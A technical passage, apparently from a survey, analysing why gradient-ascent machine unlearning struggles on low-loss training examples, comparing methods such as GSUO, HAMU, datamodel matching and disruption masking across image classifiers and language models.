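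The first part, that large gradients dominate, follows from the arithmetic above. The second part is doubtful, because it assumes that even a small step is large compared with the width of the flat region of the loss where a normal image sits, and a flat region usually tolerates larger steps. If a step lowers every margin by 2, the loss on an image with a margin of 9.2 rises from 0.0001 to 0.0007 and the model's answer doesn't change, while the loss on an image with a margin of 0 rises from 0.7 to 2.1. Images the model classifies confidently should therefore be the last to be misclassified, as they were for the damaged networks in *Challenging Forgets*.

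Li, Li and colleagues also equate a small gradient with weak memorisation. They define the strength of memorisation as the size of $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$, the influence-function estimate of how far the weights would move without the image, but approximate it by the size of $\nabla\ell$ alone. This drops the curvature $H$, which shrinks along with the loss. In a linear two-class model without regularisation, the small gradient and small curvature cancel for an image unlike any other, so removing it changes its own margin by about 1, whether its loss was 0.01 or 0.0001. If the image has twenty near-duplicates in the retain set, their curvature adds to its own and the change is only about 1/21. The cat mislabelled "truck" and the ordinary frog can therefore have equally small gradients but very different influence.

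The method itself handles small gradients well. For a normal image, GSUO trains the model towards a softened copy of its original prediction:

$$p_{\text{target}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{original}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{1}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For a boundary image, the target is the model's prediction at the centre of the nearest other class. The method then fine-tunes the model on the retain set.

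The slopes at the logits are now $p - p_{\text{target}}$. With ten classes, an original probability of 0.9999 and an illustrative $\alpha = 0.9$, the slope on the correct logit starts at 0.09, about 900 times its size under ascent. It falls to zero at the target, so the method starts quickly and has a stopping point. But that stopping point may be wrong, because the target probability in this example is 0.91, far below the 0.999 that a retrained model might give a typical frog. Only the later fine-tuning could raise the probability again.

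The experiments remove random images, about a tenth of the training data in the CIFAR tests, and not the lowest-loss ones.

| Dataset and network | Forget accuracy: original (%) | Forget accuracy: retrained (%) | Forget accuracy: ascent (%) | Forget accuracy: GSUO (%) | Test accuracy: retrained (%) | Test accuracy: GSUO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.3 | 81.2 | 96.3 | 82.3 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
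| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 99.4 | 58.7 | 97.3 | 62.9 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 98.2 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 85.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.4 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |

GSUO came close to the retrained model's forget accuracy in all four settings, and on CIFAR-10 it took 7 seconds instead of 230. But it lowered retain accuracy with VGG-16 from 99.5% to 87.0%, and its test accuracy with ViT, a transformer network, was five points below the retrained model's. Plain ascent had little effect in three settings. With ViT, it lowered forget accuracy by 9.4 points and retain accuracy by 8.3, so most of the drop in forget accuracy came from general damage to the model.

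Much of GSUO's success on forget accuracy probably comes from deciding how many images the model should get wrong. It trains every boundary image towards another class, so the share of boundary images largely sets the final accuracy, much as $\alpha$ does in PeriUn. Forget accuracy was 95.6% with all the forgotten images treated as normal and 98.8% with all of them treated as boundary images. The second figure is surprising because the method was then training every forgotten image towards a wrong class, though the fine-tuning stage may have undone the effect.

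GSUO had the lowest AUC of the methods compared on U-LiRA, the stricter per-example attack, but it was still 0.749, where 0.5 would be guessing. Although GSUO matched the average accuracy, plenty of evidence about individual images remained.

### One ascent step of the right size

GSUO replaces ascent with a different target. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that one step of ordinary ascent can be enough if its size compensates for the small gradient.

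Their network has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and one trained layer of $n$ neurons followed by fixed output weights. Long training pushes such a network towards a solution that separates the classes with small weights. At that solution, the weights are a sum of contributions from the training examples:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta N(x_i, \theta),$$

where $N$ is the network's output and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ measures how much example $i$ contributes. An ascent step on example $l$ moves the weights along that example's own term. A step of the right size removes the term exactly and leaves the others in place. For the logistic loss that size is

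$$\beta = \lambda_l\,(1 + e^{q}), \qquad q = y_l N(x_l, \theta).$$

The factor $1 + e^q$, which is about 10,000 at a loss of 0.0001, cancels the $1/(1 + e^q)$ in the gradient. The theorem scales the weights so that the smallest margin is 1, where the loss isn't tiny. But longer training mainly scales the weights up, and the same rule works after scaling.

The new weights therefore point in almost the same direction as an approximate solution for the retain set. Their cosine similarity is at least $1 - 82\varepsilon_d/m$, where $m$ is now the number of training examples and $\varepsilon_d$, at most 0.01, measures how much the inputs overlap. The original model doesn't automatically come this close. For linear models, Melamed and colleagues show that its similarity to a solution for the retain set is at most $1 - C/m$ plus error terms, for some constant $C$. When the inputs overlap little enough,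 the original model is slightly less aligned with the solution than the new weights are.

The theorem requires all the inputs to have nearly the same length and the inner product of any two to be at most $\varepsilon_d/(4mn)$. With ten examples and 100 neurons, that limit is 0.0000025, which random inputs would typically satisfy only in more than 100 billion dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The constants are probably stricter than necessary, since Melamed and colleagues' experiment used ten points in only 1,000 dimensions, and there the right step size worked and step sizes far from it gave worse results.

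Unlearning requires the model to be close to a solution for the retain set, but this isn't sufficient, because a non-linear network can have several such solutions and retraining might reach a different one. The theorem extends to a whole forget set, but each example then needs its own coefficient. Ordinary ascent gives every example the same coefficient, which is why it neglects the low-loss images in a mixed batch.

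The near-perpendicular inputs matter most for worst-case forgetting because they mean that no example has a near-duplicate, so every example resembles the mislabelled cat more than the frog. The proof shows that a small gradient isn't a fundamental obstacle to ascent, but it doesn't cover typical images, whose loss is low largely because of other images in the training set.

### Failing to move and needing to move

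A slow start is harmful only if the model has somewhere to go. Take the earlier frog and the cat labelled "truck", with the same invented losses as before. In the two-class example, with the same $\kappa$ for both:

| Photograph | Original loss | Retrained loss | Fall in margin needed | Time for plain ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.3 | $9{,}002/\kappa$ |
| Cat labelled "truck" | 0.001 | 4.6 | 11.5 | $1{,}011/\kappa$ |

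The frog's margin needs to change only a fifth as much as the cat's, but plain ascent takes nine times as long to change it. If ascent stops once the cat's margin has changed enough, the frog's loss has risen only to 0.00011. This shortfall hardly matters under the average criterion, but a sensitive membership test might still detect it.

Suppose a normalised optimiser lowers both margins at the same constant speed. By the time the cat reaches its target, the frog's margin has also fallen by 11.5, from 9.2 to −2.3, and the model misclassifies the frog. This removes the slow start but replaces slight under-forgetting with severe over-forgetting. In a real network the frog's margin would probably not fall so far, because every training step on the retained frogs pushes it back up.

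## Why retained examples keep the prediction in place

A training step on one frog photograph also changes the model's answers on other frog photographs. When an unlearning method raises the loss on a typical photograph, it also raises the loss on similar photographs in the retain set. When it then restores performance on the retain set, it lowers the loss on the forgotten photograph again. Changing the optimiser can fix the slow start of gradient ascent, but it wouldn't remove this link between similar images. Several papers have based theories on this link, but none of those below tested a forget set chosen for its low loss.

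### One step on two photographs

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the loss on a forgotten photograph and $g_r$ the gradient on a retained one. Gradient ascent adds $\eta g_f$ to the weights. If the step is small, the loss on each photograph changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with the change in the weights:

$$\Delta \ell_f \approx \eta\, \lVert g_f \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta \ell_r \approx \eta\, g_r \cdot g_f.$$

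A repair step subtracts $\eta g_r$ from the weights, which changes the forgotten photograph's loss by about $-\eta\, g_r \cdot g_f$. If the dot product is positive, each step partly reverses the other's effect. If it is zero, neither step affects the other photograph's loss. If it is negative, training on the retained photograph helps the model forget, as when training on ordinary cat photographs moves the prediction on the mislabelled cat away from "truck".

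Suppose a model has only two weights, the step size is 0.1 and $g_f = (1, 0)$. Let $g_r$ be $(0.8, 0.6)$ in the aligned case and $(0, 1)$ in the orthogonal case. After one ascent step, the method trains on the retained photograph until its loss returns to its original value.

| | Aligned gradients | Orthogonal gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten photograph's loss, change from ascent | +0.100 | +0.100 |
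| Retained photograph's loss, change from ascent | +0.080 | 0 |
| Forgotten photograph's loss, change from repair | −0.064 | 0 |
| Forgotten photograph's loss, total change | +0.036 | +0.100 |

The fraction of the forgetting that remains after the repair is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. Near-duplicates might well have a cosine of 0.99, in which case only about 2% of the forgetting remains.

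In a linear model with two classes, the angle between two examples' gradients doesn't depend on their loss. The gradient on an example is $-(1 - p)\,y\,x$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ is its label ($+1$ or $-1$), and $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. The probability affects only the gradient's length, and the image and label determine its direction, so two similar frog images have aligned gradients at any loss.

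*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports a positive cosine between the forget and retain gradients in every setting tested. The cosine was low when the forget set was a whole class, and high for random forget sets and for the fictional authors in TOFU. Some of this alignment may have little to do with image content. Scaling up the logits nearly always lowers the cross-entropy on correctly classified images, so the gradients of all these images probably share a component in that direction.

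### The least damage for a given amount of forgetting

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, use the dot product $\kappa = g_r \cdot g_f$ as a measure of how hard unlearning is, where the gradients are now averages over the two sets. At each step they look for the change in the weights $\Delta w$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta w}\; g_r \cdot \Delta w \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_f \cdot \Delta w \ge Q, \quad \lVert \Delta w \rVert \le R.$$

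The method must raise the forget loss by at least $Q$ with an update no longer than $R$, and it should do as little harm as possible to the retain set. The solution is the minimum utility cost of forgetting. Write $q = Q / (R \lVert g_f \rVert)$ for the demanded rise as a share of the largest rise that an update of length $R$ could achieve. Unless training on the retain set alone already achieves the rise, their formula simplifies to

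$$\text{cost} = R\, \lVert g_r \rVert \left( q \cos\theta - \sqrt{1 - q^2}\, \sin\theta \right).$$

The retained loss can fall during forgetting when $q$ is below $\sin\theta$, but it must rise when $q$ is above $\sin\theta$. With the aligned gradients above, a method can reach up to 60% of the fastest possible forgetting rate without raising the loss on the retained photograph. At a cosine of 0.99, it can reach only 14%.

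The HAMU algorithm estimates both gradients from small batches at every step. It trains normally on the retain set if that would raise the forget loss enough. Otherwise, it moves along $g_f$ just far enough to achieve $Q$ and uses the rest of the permitted update length to lower the retained loss in a perpendicular direction. It stops when no permitted update can achieve $Q$ without raising the retained loss.

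To test the measure, Chen and colleagues used one whole CIFAR-10 class as the forget set and replaced a growing share of it with random images. The estimated $\kappa$ rose almost in proportion to that share, with correlations of 0.994 and 0.986 for two versions of HAMU. At 75%, only HAMU noticeably improved one of the two losses without worsening the other. When the whole forget set was random, even the version of HAMU that guarantees forgetting harmed performance on the retain set. In a language model trained on TOFU, $\kappa$ was 0.0004 when the retain set had no duplicates of the forgotten text and 0.0006 when it contained paraphrases of that text.

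For a lowest-loss forget set, the theory predicts a high cost if the retain set contains similar images. But the cost could instead be low. It rises with $\kappa$ only for gradients of fixed length, and a lowest-loss set has very short gradients, so the dot product of the forget and retain gradients may be tiny even if the angle between them is small. HAMU might not even start, because with the default settings its problem has a solution only if the lengths of the two gradients multiply to at least 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that gradients in their experiments were usually longer than 1, but such lengths are unlikely for images that the model predicts almost perfectly.

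These experiments also count a higher loss on the forgotten examples as better forgetting, whatever loss a retrained model would have on them. The harm to retained examples therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to match a retrained model. For an ordinary frog image, a method that can't raise the loss much without worsening predictions on other frog images may already be close enough to retraining.

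### When ascent moves away from the retrained model

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that ascent fails because the forget and retain sets are statistically dependent. The argument is simplest for random forget sets, on which a retrained model should be about as accurate as on the test set. They prove that the probability of a difference of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

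$$2\exp(-2\,|S|\,\varepsilon^2),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of forgotten examples. For 5,000 images and a difference of three percentage points, this is about 1 in 4,000. A method that pushes forget accuracy well below the retrained model's test accuracy has therefore almost certainly gone too far. The bound doesn't cover lowest-loss sets, but a retrained model should do better on those than on test images, so the same push would overshoot by more.

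They also analyse logistic regression, with an exponential loss in place of the usual one and a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The data fall into groups that don't overlap, and the examples in each group all push the same single weight upwards. Let $s_D$, $s_R$ and $s_F$ be one group's share of the whole dataset, the retain set and the forget set. Their solutions for that group's weight then simplify to

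$$w_{\text{original}} = W\!\left(\frac{s_D}{\lambda}\right), \quad w_{\text{retrained}} = W\!\left(\frac{s_R}{\lambda}\right), \quad w_{\text{descent-ascent}} = W\!\left(\frac{s_R - s_F}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $W(z)$ is the Lambert function, the number $w$ for which $w e^w = z$.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 110 of them in the group, and the forget set has 100 examples, 10 of them in the group. The group then makes up 11% of the dataset, 11.1% of the retain set and 10% of the forget set. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the original weight is 1.807, and retraining raises it slightly, to 1.813. Descent-ascent lowers it to 0.606, which is almost 200 times further from the retrained weight than the original was. The weight moves in the wrong direction from the first step, so stopping early can't help. The retained examples still support the weight, but the method averages over each set separately,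 so the 100 forgotten examples count as much as the 900 retained ones. Scaling down the ascent term would reduce the error.

The formulas give a different result for a lowest-loss forget set. The groups with the most examples have the largest weights and so the lowest loss, which means the rule would select from the largest group. Suppose that group has 300 examples and the forget set is 100 of them. Retraining now lowers the weight from 2.49 to 2.28 because the group has shrunk. Descent-ascent also moves the weight in the right direction at first, but it has no solution to converge to, so the weight keeps falling without limit. In this model, a lowest-loss forget set leads to severe over-forgetting unless the method stops in time.

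Training on the retain set afterwards may not repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a small non-linear example with 14 points at four positions, where four positive points share one position. The original model misclassifies only one point, a negative. Retraining without two of those four positive points keeps the same boundary and the same single error. Descent-ascent instead cancels the two retained points against the two forgotten ones, as if all four had been removed. The boundary moves to classify the negative point correctly, but misclassifies both retained positives. This solution is a local minimum, so ordinary fine-tuning can leave the model there.

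### What happened on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested nine CIFAR-10 forget sets of 10 to 500 images on a ResNet-9. They chose three of the sets at random. For the other six, they used a matrix of how much each training image influences the model's answers on the others, and took images that lie far along one of the matrix's two main directions. These images affect many predictions in a similar way.

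They measured success with KLoM, the KL divergence of margins, which Georgiev and colleagues introduced. It compares the distribution of an image's margin across 100 unlearned models with its distribution across 100 retrained ones, and is 0 when the two are identical. KLoM is close to the per-example criterion. They tried 35 settings of plain ascent and 48 of descent-ascent.

Most runs either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. For 10 random images, some settings of plain ascent seemed to work, but identifying them required comparing the results with retrained models. For images far along the first main direction, no run showed signs of unlearning. For one set of 100 images along the second main direction, some descent-ascent runs improved results on the forget set without breaking the model, using about 25% of the compute needed for retraining.

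These results show that ascent is unreliable, but they don't isolate dependence as the cause. The original model also differed greatly from the retrained one on the influential images, so there was more to unlearn. An image with twenty near-duplicates in the retain set also depends strongly on that set, but there is almost nothing to unlearn.

MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is closer to that second case because many of its images are near-duplicates. When the forget set was 10% of the data, the original model's KLoM was 1.79 on the forget set and 1.71 on validation images, which neither it nor the retrained model had trained on. The original model's outputs were therefore about as close to the retrained model's on images it had seen as on images it hadn't. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn that any method can appear to succeed on such data by doing very little. This warning probably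 also applies to lowest-loss forget sets.

### Shared curvature and resistance to ascent

When every example's gradient is zero, the dot product can't predict what happens next. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) therefore studies the curvature of the loss. Close to a minimum $w^*$, the gradient on example $i$ is about $H_i(w - w^*)$, where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that example's loss. The paper examines whether small random displacements grow or decay when a method combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set.

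Their answer depends on coherence, which measures how far the examples share the same curved directions. For a single set of examples,

$$S_{ij} = \lVert H_i^{1/2} H_j^{1/2} \rVert_F, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_i \lambda_{\max}(H_i)}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the subscript $F$ marks the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If each of $n$ examples has one equally curved direction, $\sigma$ is $n$ when the directions coincide and 1 when they are perpendicular. For unlearning, Chang and Khanna first combine the curvatures of each pair of one retained and one forgotten example, and then compute $\sigma$ over all the pairs. The model escapes the minimum if

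$$\eta\,\lambda_{\max}(D)\,\bigl[\alpha\, n_r\, b_f + (1-\alpha)\, n_f\, b_r\bigr] \ge \sqrt{2}\,\sigma, \qquad b_r = \sqrt{n_r/B - 1}, \quad b_f = \sqrt{n_f/B - 1},$$

where $D$ is the average combined curvature, $\alpha$ the weight on ascent, $B$ the batch size, and $n_r$ and $n_f$ the sizes of the retain and forget sets. Higher coherence raises the threshold. When the two sets curve in the same directions, descent on one cancels ascent on the other, and the weights stay near the minimum.

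This theory predicts that typical images resist ascent because they share features with many others, and that images the model has memorised individually should be easier to move. Chang and Khanna sum this up as "the more you memorize, the easier you forget". They count leaving the original minimum as success, whereas Zhao and colleagues, who find that weakly memorised images are the easiest to unlearn, compare the result with a retrained model. Both findings can hold because the prediction on a typical image can be hard to move but already close to the retrained model's.

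Their proof of the link with memorisation is also fairly weak. It uses a two-layer network whose inputs mix a shared signal with random noise, and compares the upper bound on coherence when the signal is very strong with the bound when it is very weak. The bounds differ by a factor of at most two, and the actual coherence could be well below either.

The experiment on real images is more informative. Chang and Khanna trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of random noise in the images, which makes the network memorise more, and then applied descent-ascent to a tenth of the training set. The forget loss started at about 0.002 at every noise level. For noise variances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, it averaged 0.18, 0.17 and 1.14 after 250 steps, and 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6 after 450 steps.

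The starting losses were nearly equal, so they can't explain why the loss rose faster with the most noise. That supports the idea that shared features hold predictions in place. But the two lower noise levels gave similar results, and the standard deviations were often as large as the averages. The experiment also compares differently trained networks, whereas worst-case forgetting compares images within one network.

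### Predicting what the retrained model would say

All the ascent methods above lack a target for each image. Georgiev and colleagues point out that even the direction may be wrong. Ascent assumes that retraining would raise the loss on forgotten examples and leave it unchanged on retained ones. If the forget set contains images very similar to a retained one, retraining can raise the loss on the retained image too.

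The first experiment used oracle matching, which assumes that a retrained model's outputs are known. It fine-tunes the original model to reproduce those outputs on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set, by minimising the squared difference. The results were close to those of full retraining on forgotten, retained and validation images, with less than 5% of the computation. Retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of its full computation to do as well on the forget set. A sample of about 4% of the training data was enough to keep most retained predictions right. Once the model had unlearned an image, its output on that image rarely got worse again, whereas with SCRUB many images overshot at different times.

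A real user doesn't have the retrained model's outputs, so Georgiev and colleagues predict them with datamodels. A datamodel estimates how much each training example $i$ contributes to the model's output on an image $x$. Call this contribution $\beta_i(x)$. The predicted output after retraining is the original output minus the contributions of the forget set:

$$h(x) = f_x(w_o) - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i(x).$$

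Datamodel matching then fine-tunes the model to reproduce $h(x)$. In tests, it did nearly as well as matching the true outputs and beat all the earlier gradient-based methods it was compared with.

The sum includes the effects of forgotten images on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the ten nearly identical photographs of an unusual car raises its own margin by 1 and each of the others' by 0.8. Subtracting only a photograph's own contribution would lower its margin from 9.2 to 8.2, but removing all ten photographs lowers it to 1. Georgiev and colleagues found that using only each image's effect on itself worked just as well as the full sum for random forget sets but noticeably worse for a set of related images.

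For a typical frog photograph with many similar images in the retain set, the contributions should be small and the target close to the original output. Matching would then correctly leave the model's output on that photograph almost unchanged. Nobody has tested how accurate the predictions are on a lowest-loss set, where an error of one or two units in the margin could be larger than the change being predicted.

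The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Georgiev and colleagues retrained between 1,000 and 40,000 networks to estimate the datamodels. They left this out of the computation they reported because one set of datamodels can serve many deletion requests. An approximation called TRAK needs about a thousandth of the computation, and gave worse results than the full method but better ones than earlier methods. Matching also changed the model's outputs on some retained images too much, perhaps because it undid the original model's overfitting to them.

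Georgiev and colleagues also ran a linear regression whose results seem to conflict with those from logistic regression. They removed 5 random points from a set of 100 in 400 dimensions. Descent-ascent at first moved quickly towards the retrained model, then passed it and diverged. The difference probably comes from the data. With so many dimensions, each point has a direction largely its own, like the mislabelled cat, so ascent along that direction initially moves the model towards the retrained one. In the logistic model, the forgotten and retained examples share one direction, as near-duplicate frogs do.

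### Unlearning without the retain set

Plain gradient ascent uses only the model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that in some cases no algorithm can find the right target from these alone.

Suppose a learner returns the smallest number labelled positive. One dataset has positives at 3, 4 and 50, and another has them at 3, 40 and 50. Both produce the model "3". If someone asks to delete the example at 3, retraining gives "4" for the first dataset and "40" for the second. A forget-only algorithm receives the same input in both cases, so it can't produce the retrained model in both.

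Suppose $N$ datasets produce the same model, but deleting the same examples from each and retraining produces clearly different models. If the unlearning algorithm leaves a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, then the Rényi divergence between unlearning and retraining is at least about $\log N$ for some of these datasets. For the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no finite bound on this divergence can hold for every dataset.

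The alternative is to store more during training. In Radić and colleagues' construction, if the learner above has 1,024 possible positions for each training example, its ordinary output carries 10 bits of information about the data. Supporting any deletion of up to 100 examples takes about 1,000 bits, provided the algorithm almost always recovers the right answer.

The frog and the mislabelled cat raise the same difficulty because both can have a loss of 0.001, and ascent doesn't receive the retained images that support the frog's label and contradict the cat's. A large network may still hold enough information to tell them apart, since it could, for example, classify other photographs of cats correctly. The bounds allow for this because they concern the worst dataset, not low-loss images in particular. They also don't apply to methods such as SCRUB and NegGrad+, which use the retain set.

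### What remains after sparing the retained data

One reply to all these problems is to avoid damaging the retained predictions in the first place. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, do this with disruption masking. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the unlearning objective, which for ascent is $-g_f$. For each weight separately, the update uses

$$g_{\text{masked}} = g_u\,\mathbf{1}[g_u\, g_r > 0],$$

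where the last factor is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign and 0 if they don't.

The method changes a weight only if the change should help both goals. It takes the signs of $g_r$ from a running average over many batches, so that one unusual batch doesn't determine which weights can change.

Sondej and colleagues removed programming skill and biological knowledge from three small language models, then trained them on the removed material again to see how much came back. Their full method did 40% better than an earlier one called TAR, and masking accounted for most of the improvement. This is evidence that sparing retained data helps suppress an ability, but it doesn't show that the result resembles a retrained model.

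When the gradients conflict, masking can leave nothing to update. In the two-weight example, $g_u$ is $(-1, 0)$ and the aligned $g_r$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The signs disagree on the first weight, and ascent doesn't change the second, so the mask blocks the whole step. A projection removes only the part of $g_f$ that lies along $g_r$, leaving $(0.36, -0.48)$. Adding a small multiple of this to the weights leaves the retained loss unchanged to first order and raises the forgotten loss at 36% of the original speed, the same share that remained after the earlier repair step.

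*Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) removes the part of the forget gradient that lies in the span of the retained gradients. The update vanishes only if the whole forget gradient lies in that span, and the paper reports that projection rarely stops forgetting in practice, at least in language models. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that where the forget and retained gradients conflict strongly along a single direction, any small update along it that helps one goal harms the other. Filters can also let damage through because, according to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), the sample of retained data that guides the filter never matches the real damage exactly. The paper also reports that masking whole rows and columns of a weight matrix catches more of the damage than masking single weights.

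A good projection would remove nearly all of the gradient for a frog with twenty near-duplicates in the retain set. That is a failure if the model must get the frog wrong, but it is roughly what retraining would do. In linear regression, if the original and retrained models both fit the retained data exactly, the difference between their weights can't change any retained prediction, so it must be perpendicular to every retained example. Georgiev and colleagues' regression came close to this case. The retained points spanned 24% of the forgotten points' squared length but less than 0.01% of the change that retraining made to the weights. Projection therefore gives nearly the right direction for updating a linear model, but the method still needs a target to determine how far to move the weights.

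## Typical and unusual text in language models

Nearly all the evidence on low-loss examples comes from image classifiers. Related examples are similarly linked in language models, where unlearning an ordinary sentence also changes the model's predictions on sentences like it. But low loss has more possible causes in text, and for some low-loss passages, retraining without them would completely change the model's predictions on them. No language-model study published by December 2026 appears to select the examples with the lowest loss or perplexity as its forget set, so the evidence for language models is indirect.

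### Several reasons for a low loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text $x$ of $T$ tokens is usually the average

$$\ell(w; x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and its perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, so the two give the same ranking. All four texts below could have a very low loss.

| Why the loss is low | Example | Effect of retraining without one document |
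|---|---|---|
| The text follows a general pattern | A list that counts "item 1, item 2, item 3" | Almost none |
| Many documents state the same fact | "Paris is the capital of France" | Almost none |
| The training data contains many exact copies | A paragraph from a common software licence | Little, while other copies remain |
| The model memorised one document | A random password on a page that the model trained on 100 times | The model can no longer produce the password |

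In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) classified the text that a family of language models can reproduce word for word. They counted a passage if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Most of these passages had at least six copies in the training data, and these were often licences, religious texts or web-page boilerplate. Passages with few copies and no simple pattern made up 4.5% of the total for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 11.3% for the largest (12 billion). Low perplexity was a good sign that a model could reproduce a rare passage, but it was almost no help in predicting this for highly duplicated text. A lowest-loss forget set would therefore probably contain a lot of boilerplate, not all of it memorised.

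Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the classifier memorisation score to text by using the share of a document's tokens that models predict correctly. They trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Two nearly identical reports about stock options scored about 0.036, and a news bulletin written in capitals scored 0.65. Documents with more duplicates tended to have lower scores.

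These models also fitted their training data much less closely than image classifiers do. After 60 passes through a collection of web pages, they correctly predicted 44% of the training tokens and 28% of the tokens on new pages. Ties at zero loss should therefore be less of a problem in text, but a loss ranking will depend more on how predictable each text is.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a high loss on the few tokens that matter. Suppose a 50-token form letter ends with a four-digit code, one token per digit. The original model has a loss of 0.01 on each ordinary token and 0.02 on each digit, so it gives the whole code a probability of 92%. A retrained model does no better than chance on the code, with a loss of 2.3 per digit, so it gives the whole code a probability of 0.01%. Yet its average loss on the letter is only 0.19, because the other 46 tokens are as predictable as before.

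### Retraining without text the model can complete

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments to retrain language models from scratch. The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model.

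The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Some had near-duplicates in the remaining data, some shared shorter stretches of text with it, and others followed a pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted passages that partly matched the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%.

This is close to a test of low-loss text, since a model that completes 25 tokens exactly will usually have a low loss on them. The original model completes every sequence by construction, so the do-nothing gap is about 60 points after exact deletion and 99 points after the stricter deletion. The gap was only 6.9 points for the lowest-loss CIFAR-10 images in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. A likely reason is that a classifier only has to pick one of ten labels, and thousands of similar images support the correct one, while a language model has to produce 25 correct tokens in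 a row. There may be a lot to unlearn when a model can recite a text, even though its loss on that text is low.

### Ordinary sentences and random strings

*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct comparison of typical and unusual text. The researchers trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German, using about 4.6 million sentence pairs. They added sets of 512 ordinary sentence pairs and sets of 512 "canaries", which are random strings of ten characters. Each set appeared 1, 10 or 100 times in training. They used a model trained without any of these sets as the retrained model.

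The unlearning method was plain gradient ascent in batches of 32, so one pass over a forget set took 16 steps. To measure what remained, Baluta and colleagues compared each forgotten text with $n$ texts $r_j$ of the same kind that no model had trained on. With $L$ as the total loss over a text's tokens,

$$g(x; w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(w; x)}{L(w; x) + L(w; r_j)}, \qquad \text{exposure} = \log_2 g(x; w_r) - \log_2 g(x; w_u),$$

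where $w_r$ are the reference model's weights and $w_u$ the unlearned model's. An exposure of 0 matches the reference model, a positive value means under-forgetting and a negative value means over-forgetting. If a canary has a loss of 10 and every comparison string has a loss of 30, $g$ is 0.25. The reference model should give about 0.5, so the exposure is 1.

After 16 steps, the ordinary sentences had fallen to the lowest exposure, but translation quality had dropped quickly. Unlearning the canaries did much less damage, but their average exposure had not fallen below 1. Unusual text needed more steps but had the better overall trade-off between forgetting and translation quality. The reference model translated about as well as the original, so the damage from unlearning ordinary sentences came from the method rather than the loss of 512 sentence pairs.

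Baluta and colleagues take an exposure of 1 to mean that the model still partly remembers the canaries, which is correct for the formula above. But they also mention a ceiling set by the number of comparison strings, which is a feature of an older measure based on ranks. On that measure, a string the model was not trained on scores 1. If their graphs use the older measure for the canaries, the model had forgotten them more completely than they suggest.

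Unlearning one set of ordinary sentences also lowered the exposure of similar sentences elsewhere in the training data. The exposure of similar sentences outside the training data changed by at most about 0.1. Baluta and colleagues use this spread to explain the damage to translation quality, but they measured that quality on sentences outside the training data, where exposure barely changed. Exposure may not reflect the damage because it compares each sentence's loss with the losses on other unseen sentences, so it stays the same if all of them rise together.

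Baluta and colleagues also compared each sentence's difficulty, defined as its loss under the reference model, with how much the original model had memorised it. The correlation was weak for sentences seen once and strong for those seen 100 times. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because memorisation is roughly the loss under the reference model minus the loss under the original model. After 100 repetitions, the loss under the original model is small for every sentence, so memorisation nearly equals difficulty. As with image classifiers, the original model's loss is then a poor indicator of how much there is to unlearn.

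Unlearning harder sentences gave slightly better trade-offs than unlearning easier ones, with less over-forgetting. This agrees with the results for images, where aggressive methods over-forget typical examples the most. But the comparison used random sentences and plain gradient ascent without training on the retain set, so it doesn't show how other methods would perform on the lowest-loss text.

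### Facts that appear in many documents

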